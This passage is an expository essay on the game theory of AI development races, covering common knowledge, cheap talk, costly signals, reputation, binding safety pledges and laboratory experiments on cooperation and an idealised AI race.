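Morris and Shin point out that a player can follow this rule without thinking about anyone's beliefs about beliefs, so the theory doesn't require implausible reasoning from executives. How many levels of belief people actually consider is a question for psychology experiments. Morris and Shin also show that both equilibria return if public information is precise enough compared with private information. A risk estimate that all the companies read and trusted could therefore make restraint possible again between 10%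 and 18%. Racing would remain an equilibrium too, so the companies would still need some way to settle on restraint.

### Four things to know in common

Restraint depends on common knowledge, or something close to it, of how great the danger is, whether each side prefers mutual restraint, what each side is actually doing, and what its promise means. Public statements can establish some of these much better than others.

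A joint statement about the danger can show everyone at once how many insiders will publicly endorse a view, as one signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies did in July 2026. Bringing rivals to a common estimate of the danger is much harder. Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior beliefs cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. Suppose two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other gets tails and says 1/3. After hearing each other, both say 1/2. AI executives, by contrast, have announced very different estimates of the risk for years without converging. They may have started from different assumptions, or they may doubt each other's judgment or sincerity, and repeating the numbers doesn't resolve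 any of these problems.

A company's preference for mutual restraint is even harder to establish by speaking, because a company that planned to race could say the same words. A public promise makes it common knowledge that the company made the promise. Whether it is also common knowledge that the company means it depends on Lewis's third condition, that the statement indicates this to those who hear it. A statement still has some value if companies that want restraint have been keeping quiet, because their rivals have to guess what they want and may underestimate their interest in restraint.

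Public statements do little to prove conduct. If a company repeatedly announces that it has stopped a training run, its rivals will still want evidence, such as electricity bills. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries whose interests favor cooperation need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. The findings should also go to all parties openly. If an inspector privately assures Alder that Birch has stopped, Alder still doesn't know whether Birch has heard the same about Alder.

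Public statements are most useful for clarifying what a promise means. "We will stop if the others do" could refer to two American companies or to every developer in the world. If Alder means the first and Birch means the second, Alder will wait for Birch to stop when Birch thinks it never promised to. Companies can settle this by stating publicly who "the others" are, which kinds of training count and what evidence of a stop they will accept. If they repeat the same terms after each new model or change of leadership, rivals can tell that the promise still applies. Repeating the promise in wording that keeps changing makes its meaning less clear.

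Repetition also reaches people who missed the earlier statements. If each statement has an independent 70% chance of reaching a rival's decision-makers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of three will reach them. But this helps only if the rival missed the earlier statements. A rival who heard the first statement and did not believe it has little reason to believe an identical third one.

Common knowledge can also work against restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, common knowledge of the payoffs and of both players' rationality ensures that both race. The philosopher David Hume described a similar problem in 1740, with two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but whoever gets help first will have no reason to return it. Both understand this, so neither helps, and both lose part of their crop. At a 5% risk and D = 9W, Alder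 and Birch are in the same position. If Alder mistakenly thought the risk was 20% and that Birch agreed, it might hold back, but a convincing public report that the true figure was 5% would lead both to race.

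## When announcements are believed: cheap talk, costly signals, reputation and penalties

A promise to hold back can be common knowledge and still be a lie. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it binds no one and has no direct effect on payoffs. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that such a promise gives the listener no information, even in an assurance game, where both players would like to keep it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the argument with two hunters. The hunters' payoffs, relabelled for a race, are as follows.

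| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Race | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player who plans to hold back wants the rival to hold back too. So does a player who plans to race, because racing yields a payoff of 8 if the rival holds back and only 7 if the rival races. Both would therefore promise to hold back, so the promise doesn't help the rival tell which kind of player it faces. The rival needs to be 87.5% confident that the other player will hold back before doing the same. The one-round AI race has the same problem, since a company that intends to race gains (1 − p)W if its rival holds back.

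Farrell and Rabin separate two properties of a message about one's own plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together, the message "I'm going to the Italian place" has both properties. A promise of restraint in a prisoner's dilemma has neither, so talk should fail. In an assurance game, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

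Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic here but suspect that talk will help anyway. A player who expects to be believed gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it, so the only players with a reason to lie are those who have already decided to race or who doubt that the rival will believe them. Farrell had suggested earlier that Aumann's objection is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they send the message first. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found some support for this in the laboratory. An AI company's promise to pause should therefore be more credible before it has paid for its next training run than afterwards.

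A promise to cooperate for as long as the other side does can also be made in bad faith. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm profits from its rival's cut for a round even if it never meant to cut its own output. They add that if punishment left a cheat worse off than if the two had never started cooperating, a firm that planned to cheat would do better to keep quiet.

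### How free messages can stop an arms race

Aumann's players know each other's payoffs, but *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption. In its model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, which can include political and moral costs, but not the other's. Suppose each country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a country gains 0.05 from being the only one with the new weapons and loses 1.2 from being the only one without them.

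Countries whose cost is below 0.05 arm whatever the other does. These committed racers are 5% of all the countries there could be, and the remaining 95% prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome. If x is the chance that the rival arms, a country should arm when its cost is at most

0.05(1 − x) + 1.2x.

With x at 5%, that comes to about 0.11, so the 11% of countries with the lowest costs should arm. But then x is 11%, and the figure rises to 17%. Repeating the calculation gives 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. Both countries arm with certainty, although there is a 90% chance that neither is a committed racer. Making committed racers rarer only adds steps to the chain. In general, the fear spreads to everyone if, for every cost c, the share of countries with costs up to c times the loss from being caught unarmed is at least c. If too few countries have low costs, the chain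 stops partway.

The chain resembles the one in a global game, but here the two countries' costs are independent, and the problem arises because neither country knows what the other wants.

Now let both countries send a free message, Dove or Hawk, before they decide. The obvious arrangement, in which peaceful countries say Dove and aggressive ones say Hawk, does not work. An aggressive country would rather be mistaken for a peaceful one, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that under this arrangement an arms race is still certain. A less obvious one does work:

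- Normal countries, with high costs, say Dove. They hold back if the other country says Dove too.
- Very tough countries, with the lowest costs, also say Dove, and then arm. All the committed racers are in this group.
- Fairly tough countries, in between, say Hawk. They hold back if the other says Hawk too.

If one says Dove and the other Hawk, both arm.

Fairly tough countries say Hawk because they care most about doing whatever the rival does, and saying Hawk removes all doubt about what will happen. If both countries say Hawk, both can safely hold back, because a committed racer would have said Dove. Normal countries benefit because the nervous middle group has identified itself. A country that hears Dove is slightly more likely than before to be facing a committed racer (5.9% instead of 5%), but it no longer has to worry about countries that would have armed only because they were afraid,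 and this breaks the chain of countries arming out of fear.

The paper's equations give the following results for this example.

| Share of committed racers | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without talk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as committed racers become rarer, but it falls slowly. Even when only one country in a thousand is a committed racer, restraint fails 15% of the time, mostly because a very tough country has deceived a normal one. They show that no cheap-talk equilibrium can prevent such deception without making an arms race certain. Their historical example is Adolf Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to respect it. Normal countries accept the risk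 because they would otherwise face an arms race every time, and every type of country does better on average with talk than without it.

In this example, the equations have no solution once committed racers exceed about 8%, and the arrangement no longer works. It also requires both sides to speak and both to act, real uncertainty about preferences, and little temptation to strike first. Even then, countries can ignore each other's messages, and then have no reason to choose their own carefully. Farrell and Rabin call this babbling and think it implausible among people who share a language, but rivals who dismiss each other's statements as public relations come close to it.

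For AI companies, this implies that a Dove message is informative only because some competitors send Hawk. If every chief executive says they would pause if the others did, the statement doesn't show which of them would actually do so. A company that openly says it will not pause makes the others' promises somewhat more informative.

Hostile statements are also easier to believe than friendly ones because they risk provoking a reaction. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), a state that feels threatened can build arms, find new allies or strike first, so other states have a reason not to threaten it lightly. A company takes a similar risk when it announces that it will race regardless, but not when it promises restraint.

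### Signals that cost something

A racer can copy any message that requires no sacrifice. In a model published in 2000, the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied reassurance that requires one. The model divides a contest into a small first round and a larger second one. Sincere players prefer mutual restraint to everything else, while racers would rather exploit a rival who holds back. If the first round is the right size, holding back in it can reveal which kind of player someone is.

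Suppose sincere players and racers both get 1 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone. A sincere player gets 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing against a restrained rival, while a racer gets 2 and 3 respectively. A sincere player will hold back only if at least 50% confident that the other will too. Since each player thinks the other is only 30% likely to be sincere, both race in a single round.

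Suppose the first round carries a share *a* of the stakes. A racer that imitates restraint in that round gives up *a*, whichever kind of rival it meets. In return, it has a 30% chance of gaining 2(1 − *a*) in the second round by exploiting a rival that trusts it. Imitation is no longer worthwhile once *a* reaches 37.5%, while a sincere player is willing to go first as long as *a* is at most 60%. If the first round carries half the stakes, for example, only sincere players hold back in it, and two sincere players can then trust each other completely. As in Kydd's model, this can work even when initial trust is low.

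However, the first step has to be large, which is a problem for AI. If superintelligence determines nearly everything, all the earlier stages together may account for only a few percent of the stakes. A racer could then show restraint in every one of them and give up little.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, by paying for something now whatever happens later, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word. In Fearon's account, leaders tie their hands by speaking publicly, because voters will punish them for backing down. Many actions do both. Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilizing an army costs money immediately and also changes a state's prospects in a war. Likewise, an AI company that sold half its chips would lose computing power immediately and be less able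 to race afterwards.

Whether a sunk cost can identify sincere companies depends on who gains more from being believed. In the earlier one-round AI race with W = 1 and D = 9, suppose that each company can first make a public sacrifice, and that worried companies hold back if both have made it. A worried company that puts the risk at 20% gains 1.80 when mutual racing turns into mutual restraint. A racer that puts the risk at 5% gains 0.95 when its rival holds back. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is worried, the worried company would sacrifice up to 0.54 to be believed, while the racer would sacrifice only up to about 0.29. A sacrifice worth 40% of the prize would therefore tell them apart, because only the worried company would make it.

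But suppose the racer agrees that the risk is 20% and wants to win three times as much as the worried company does. It gains 2.40 from a trusting rival and would sacrifice up to 0.72, which is more than the worried company would. Burning money can therefore show that a company is afraid of the technology if its less frightened rivals don't want to win more than it does, but it can't show that a company lacks ambition.

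### Reassurance from a state that expects to win

Promises of restraint are hardest to believe when they come from a state that may soon be too powerful for anyone to punish. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to keep an adversary that expects to be overpowered from attacking first. The restraint they discuss concerns how AI is used rather than how fast it is developed.

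Even a sincere promise of restraint can become worthless by the time it matters, for two reasons. First, costs that matter to a country today may be trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and power may alter those already there.

In Patell and Guest's formal model, sunk costs achieve nothing. An aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to avoid an early attack, so it pays whatever the restrained state would pay, waits until it is dominant and then does as it likes. Costs spread over time, such as the upkeep of a research program, also achieve nothing if the state has to pay them whatever it does. Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Aggressive and restrained states then both make the promise and keep it, so adversaries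 never learn which kind they face but don't need to know.

Ordinary reputational penalties are unlikely to be that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when doing so benefited the country, and a dominant state would need other governments' goodwill less. They see more promise in deposits that a state recovers only by keeping its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. They concede that nobody knows how large such a deposit would have to be, that a state powerful enough to overrun its adversaries might take it back, and that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

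A more radical option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with aggression. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and adversaries would have to verify that the known systems refuse and that no secret ones exist. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that locking in an AI's behavior this firmly would be dangerous in itself, because mistakes would be hard to correct.

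Their more hopeful argument is that an adversary can hold back from war without being certain it is safe. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can deliver such dominance, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then abuse it. Together these put the danger at 15%. If a preventive war would be a fifth as bad for the adversary as being overpowered, war makes sense only when the danger is above 20%. Modest reassurance could then be enough to keep its estimate below 20%, though it would make little difference to an adversary whose estimate began at 80%.

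### What repetition adds

A listener who hears a promise several times should become more confident only if sincere companies are more likely than racers to do what the listener observes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a sincere company acts this way) / (chance that a racer does).

Suppose a company thinks its rival is 30% likely to be sincere, which is odds of 3 to 7. A sincere rival keeps each pledge with a probability of 0.95, and a racer, trying to look sincere, keeps it with a probability of 0.6. Each kept pledge then multiplies the odds that the rival is sincere by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. The second column below shows the result. In the third column, racers keep their pledges as often as sincere companies do. In the last column, racers still keep 60% of pledges on average,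 but six in ten of them keep every pledge and the other four keep none.

| Kept pledges | Racers keep 60% | Racers keep 95% | Six in ten racers keep all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 30% | 39% |
| 3 | 63% | 30% | 38% |
| 6 | 87% | 30% | 34% |

In the second column, two kept pledges are enough for the one-round race at a 20% risk, which requires 44% confidence. A 12% risk requires 81% confidence, which takes six kept pledges. A broken pledge lowers trust more than a kept one raises it, because it divides the odds by eight. After three kept pledges and one broken one, trust is about 17%, and the rival would need to keep almost five more pledges to make up for the breach.

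The third column describes pledges that companies can keep without sacrificing anything, as is true of most public statements. The last column shows why a long record can earn little more trust than a short one. The first pledge exposes the careless racers, and later ones only confirm that the rival is either sincere or a disciplined imitator. Trust even gradually falls as the record grows, because sincere companies occasionally break a pledge and disciplined imitators never do. New pledges add trust only if they test something the old ones did not, for example by requiring a larger sacrifice.

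Conversation can achieve more than repeating a statement. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that long exchanges can achieve more than a single message in games where one player knows more than the other. A company has such an exchange when it answers its rivals' questions and adjusts its terms in response, rather than reissuing the same statement every quarter. Repetition still helps offset the loss of trust over time. If a company has a 10% chance each year of coming under leaders who would rather race, rivals' trust in its restraint falls from 63% to 57% after a year of silence. Patell and Guest make a similar case for continuous diplomacy, because it provides fresh evidence about intentions that may be shifting.

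### Reputation, and the pledge that matters most

So far, racers have imitated sincere companies with a fixed probability, but a calculating racer would choose when to imitate. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson analyzed this in 1982 for a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where ordinary reasoning leads both players to race from the start. They added a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat. A calculating player then has reason to act like a committed player, because the rival will cooperate as long as it might be facing a committed player. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player races has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players hold back in most rounds.

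A rough calculation shows why a small doubt is enough. Take the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival will hold back until someone races. Make the pessimistic assumption that otherwise it races immediately. Testing the rival by holding back costs 1 if it races. If it is the cooperative type, the test gains 2 for every round that remains after this one. The test is worthwhile when

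0.05 × 2 × (remaining rounds) ≥ 0.95 × 1,

which means at least ten more rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, a 5% doubt can go a long way.

States have similar reasons to protect their word. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites the political scientist Anne Sartori's finding that a state's threats are more credible because it needs to keep its reputation in bargaining. A state caught bluffing has a harder time persuading others the next time.

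But in the model of Kreps and his colleagues, calculating players race near the end, when they have little future left to protect. The model gives every round the same stakes, whereas in an AI race the last rounds may be worth more than all the others combined. A company planning to race at the end would then keep every early pledge, since each requires little sacrifice and builds a reputation that it can exploit once, at the decisive moment. The more weight rivals give to a company's record, the more such a company gains by building a good one. A record of publishing safety tests on time is good evidence that a company will publish the next one, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a training run that it expected to win the race. Pledges that require steadily larger sacrifices help here, because they make the company decide earlier whether to race, while its rivals can still respond.

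### Reports that nobody can check

Cheap talk can also make cheating easier to catch. In Green and Porter's model, all cartel members see the same market price. In a 2016 model by the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, firms see only their own sales, not their rivals' prices or sales. Firms in this model can cooperate much better if they regularly report their sales to one another, even though nobody can verify the reports.

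When firms all charge the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. A firm that secretly undercuts the others breaks this link, so it can no longer guess what they will report. Suppose two firms each have high sales half the time when both charge the agreed price, and their sales match 90% of the time. If one undercuts, the other's sales are low 60% of the time and no longer move with the undercutter's. Each firm reports "high" or "low" in every round, and if the reports differ, the firms compete forever after.

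An honest firm's report matches its rival's 90% of the time, and a false report would match only 10% of the time, so the firm tells the truth. A cheat's best option is always to report "low", which matches 60% of the time. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, restraint is worth about 33.8 and undercutting once is worth about 31.9, so the firms hold back. If they could not talk and each had to retaliate whenever its own sales were low, they would punish each other without cause so often that undercutting would be more profitable. In this model, talk creates a public signal, the match between two reports, that a cheat can't fully control, although it doesn't prove what either firm did.

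This is the best theoretical argument for frequent, routine statements between rivals, but it is hard to apply to AI. A firm that cuts its price disturbs its rival's sales and loses information in doing so. But a laboratory that secretly trained a larger model could still report truthfully on its old one. The mechanism requires facts that both laboratories can observe only while both keep the agreement, and it isn't obvious what those would be.

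### Promises that bind

A binding commitment is believable because breaking it brings a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can choose whether to accept such a penalty. Developers compete in pairs for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds. A developer that skips safety work saves the cost of that work and moves 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

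In the model, two developers can agree before each race to develop safely, and the agreement stands only if both accept. If one accepts and then races anyway, either the other developer or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A developer that imposes the sanction also loses some speed itself. A developer that declines the agreement faces no sanction. The model has 100 developers, which tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Some pledge and punish those that break the agreement, some pledge but leave punishment to others, some pledge and then race, some openly refuse and race, and some develop safely without pledging.

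The risk of disaster determines which strategy spreads. The types of game below follow from the model's payoffs when the prize outweighs everything else.

| Risk of disaster from racing | Type of game | Without pledges or sanctions | With pledges and effective sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Racing | Racing, by developers that refuse to pledge |
| 33% to 78% | Prisoner's dilemma up to 67%, then assurance game | Racing | Mostly safe development |
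| Above 78% | Assurance game | Safe development | Safe development |

Pledges help in the middle range of risk, where developers would all be better off if they all acted safely, but race without pledges. At the lower risks in this range, the successful developers are those that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. They race against anyone who refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage over them. When the risk is below 33%, Han and colleagues count racing as beneficial innovation. Voluntary pledges allow it to continue, whereas punishing all unsafe development would often suppress it. The main attraction of their proposal is that a regulator would not need to know the true risk in advance.

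The sanctions in the model are severe. In the main case, a cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest developer. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, developers that pledge and then cheat begin to appear. One AI company probably could not slow another by two thirds, though chip suppliers or a government might. A disaster in the model also ruins only the developer that took the risk, not its safer rivals. Finally, developers in the model copy successful strategies over many races, while the race to superintelligence may happen only once.

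Neither side has to hold back alone under the agreement in this model, a useful feature that doesn't depend on copying. Treaties often work the same way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Suppose a company in the one-round AI race puts the risk at 12% and thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back. Holding back unconditionally would give it an average payoff of −0.98, because half the time it would be alone. Now suppose both can sign a binding pledge that takes effect only if the other signs, and the rival is 50% likely to sign. Signing gives an average of −0.54 and refusing gives −1.08, because refusing also cancels the rival's pledge and both then race. The company should sign however little it trusts its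 rival. This holds even at a 5% risk, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In Deadlock, where both prefer mutual racing, neither would sign. The condition ensures that no company is bound alone, but without a penalty for breach, the rival could still sign and then race.

With more companies, someone has to decide how many signatures are enough. If five companies are each 90% likely to sign, independently of one another, all five sign 59% of the time and at least four sign 92% of the time, so a threshold of four is much more likely to be met. But whether four signatures help depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes entirely from the most advanced system, the fifth company can cause the disaster by itself.

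Suppose instead that each racing company adds one percentage point to the risk, as in the earlier example with a prize of 1 and a loss of 9. If the pact takes effect once four companies sign, and the fifth races, the four get −0.09 each, which is better than the −0.26 they get when all five race. But the fifth gets 0.90, so each company would like to be the one that doesn't sign, and if two stay out, the pact never takes effect. With a threshold of five, nobody can gain by staying out, and if even one company refuses, all five race.

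## Experiments with people and with language models

Many of the models described so far have two equilibria, one in which everybody holds back and one in which everybody races, and theory alone can't settle which one real players will reach. Economists and psychologists study this by having people play simple games and paying them according to how well they do. More recently, researchers have given similar games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

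### Do people hold back when theory allows it?

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In the repeated versions, a computer ended the game after each round with a probability the players knew. The chance of another round served as the discount factor. When a game ended, participants started another under the same rules, so they could learn from experience. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

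| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Mutual restraint is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Restraint is also risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The theoretical threshold matters, because most people soon gave up on restraint where it could not be sustained. But even with experience, only about half held back where it could be. A player who expected restraint from a rival merely because it was an equilibrium would have been wrong about half the time.

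The required confidence that the rival would use grim trigger, rather than race forever, better predicted whether people held back. In one experiment, the required confidence was about 5%, and 86% of participants held back at the start of their seventh game. In another, with only 20 participants, it was 80%, and hardly anyone held back, although mutual restraint was also an equilibrium. In general, people held back about as rarely as in a dilemma played once when the required confidence was above one half. When it was below one half, they held back more often, but in some experiments most of them still raced.

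If executives behaved like these participants, they would probably choose to race in the one-round AI race at a 12% risk, where restraint requires 81% confidence. A promise would have to raise their confidence to that level to prevent this.

People apparently have to play several games before the chance of future rounds strongly affects their behavior. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases first-round restraint by 14 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Companies racing to superintelligence get no practice races, so the first column of the table, where the threshold makes much less difference, is probably the fairer comparison.

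Games with a known last round typically end in a collapse of cooperation, as the unravelling argument predicts, although many people still cooperate at the beginning. (Dal Bó or Fréchette worked on the experiments that supplied 73% of the participants, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.)

### What talk adds

In laboratory experiments, a non-binding promise to hold back in a one-round prisoner's dilemma does have an effect, although in theory it should have none. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analyzed 35 years of published experiments and found that letting people communicate significantly raised cooperation, and that a model of pure self-interest usually fitted the results badly.

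*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates from earlier studies and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can talk cooperates more than about 84% of those who can't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which corresponds to about 68%. A company's published statement is much closer to a written message than to a conversation. The effect was also stronger in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for a race with several companies.

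Balliet found no statistically significant difference between the effects of communication before a repeated dilemma and communication during it. This is only weak evidence that repetition adds nothing, because the comparison is between different experiments and could easily have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't distinguish repeating a promise from answering what the other side has just said or done, a distinction that may matter more than the number of messages. In one experiment on contributions to a shared fund, players could announce amounts and revise them immediately in response to one another, but exchanging numbers alone had almost no net effect. Free conversation, in person or in a chat room, raised contributions more than letting players punish one another did.

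Communication may increase cooperation partly because people use it to judge each other. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 41 of those points (74%) to what they call type recognition, in which participants judged how cooperative the other person was and adjusted their own choice to match. That leaves about 15 points for promises and for feeling closer to the other person.

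Laboratory results on talk are therefore a poor guide to the effects of press releases. Two chief executives may learn something about each other's character by meeting, but much less by reading each other's company websites. Even what they learn in person may not hold for the company, because its board and investors can overrule or replace the chief executive.

Public statements have a different advantage: everyone knows who has heard them. In 2014, the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Sultan Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people respond to this. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher profit, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. Some learned the payoffs privately, some through a messenger who told both partners, and some from a loudspeaker that both could hear. More participants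 tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than in either of the other conditions.

The loudspeaker gave people common knowledge of what they could gain in an assurance game. The result therefore supports announcing facts publicly, such as an agreed estimate of the danger, but is weaker evidence about whether rivals would believe a promise.

### Pledges when nobody knows the danger point

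Other experiments put a whole group at risk of a loss, as climate change does. In a 2011 study by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, groups of six could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund missed its target, everyone risked losing the money they had kept. Some groups could also make nonbinding announcements of what they intended to give, and these groups reached the target more often. Announcements helped even when some members started out richer than others, which otherwise made failure more likely.

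Everyone in those groups knew how much was enough. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know this. Their players could propose a collective target and pledge contributions before deciding how much to give. Groups nearly always avoided catastrophe when they knew exactly where the danger point lay, but cooperation collapsed, despite the pledges, when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did much less harm.

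Suppose a player saves 1 by withholding one unit but would lose 15 in a catastrophe. If the group has contributed exactly enough to prevent the catastrophe and everyone knows it, withholding the unit triggers the catastrophe and the player loses 15. If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 100 units, withholding the unit raises the risk by only one percentage point, for an expected loss of 0.15, which is less than the 1 saved. Uncertainty about the danger point therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although the catastrophe is as bad as before.

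AI companies face the harder version, since none of them knows exactly how capable a system can become before it is dangerous. Each could sincerely promise to stay below the danger point and still think one more improvement would add very little risk. A pact could address this by setting a limit that everyone can see, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, and having the others resume racing if anyone exceeds it. Crossing the limit would then bring a certain penalty from rivals, even though nobody knows where the danger point is.

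### An AI race with a two-pound prize

The experiment closest to the subject is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the model of voluntary safety pledges. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each acted as a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the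 share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, under the 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Players couldn't send messages. After each round they saw what the rival had chosen and earned, how far ahead the rival was and how much risk it had built up. They could signal restraint only by playing Safe, which meant giving up half a step, so the experiment can't show whether announcements would have helped.

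A single round of this game is the Deadlock shown earlier, but it pays at most 2.4 points, so the prize and the setback matter far more. The next table gives the average payoffs for an entire race between players who never change their choice. Its last column applies the earlier formula for required confidence.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Type of game | Required confidence |
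|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 3% |

On these figures, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have made people much more careful. Before collecting the data, Domingos and Han publicly registered a prediction that participants would choose Safe more often at the higher risk. But from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. A second registered prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, also failed.

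One reason may be that players could change their choice from round to round. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who chooses Unsafe once has a 10% chance of a setback, but otherwise beats a rival who always plays Safe. That player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie between two players who always play Safe. The rival can catch up by choosing Unsafe in the next round, but from the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. This is a small version of the breakout problem, and it arises even though the players see each other's moves immediately.

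Domingos and Han later added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in direct comparisons but not in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds and the course of the race. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of participants in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The experiment therefore gives only modest evidence that lower risk encouraged racing.

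### Following the rival

With the main predictions rejected, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. Most clearly, people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe move.

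This looks like the retaliation that supports restraint in repeated games, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allows for this by giving each group of players its own baseline. In that regression, the multiplier for a player who had just chosen Safe is about 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The multiplier is 1.8 to 1.9 in the most detailed of the later regressions. People probably did respond to their rivals, but perhaps less strongly than the headline analysis suggests.

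The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one of the two most detailed regressions, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was only just significant, and it was not significant in the other regression. By contrast, after a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind makes people take risks, though that may well be true.

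People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later. If many players copy their rivals, the first move matters a great deal, because two copiers can keep repeating whichever choice they both started with. A promise made before the race might then do the most good by changing that first move. Domingos and Han built a model of such copying, but its best fit to the data required a lot of random behavior, so the fit is weak evidence for any particular account of how people chose.

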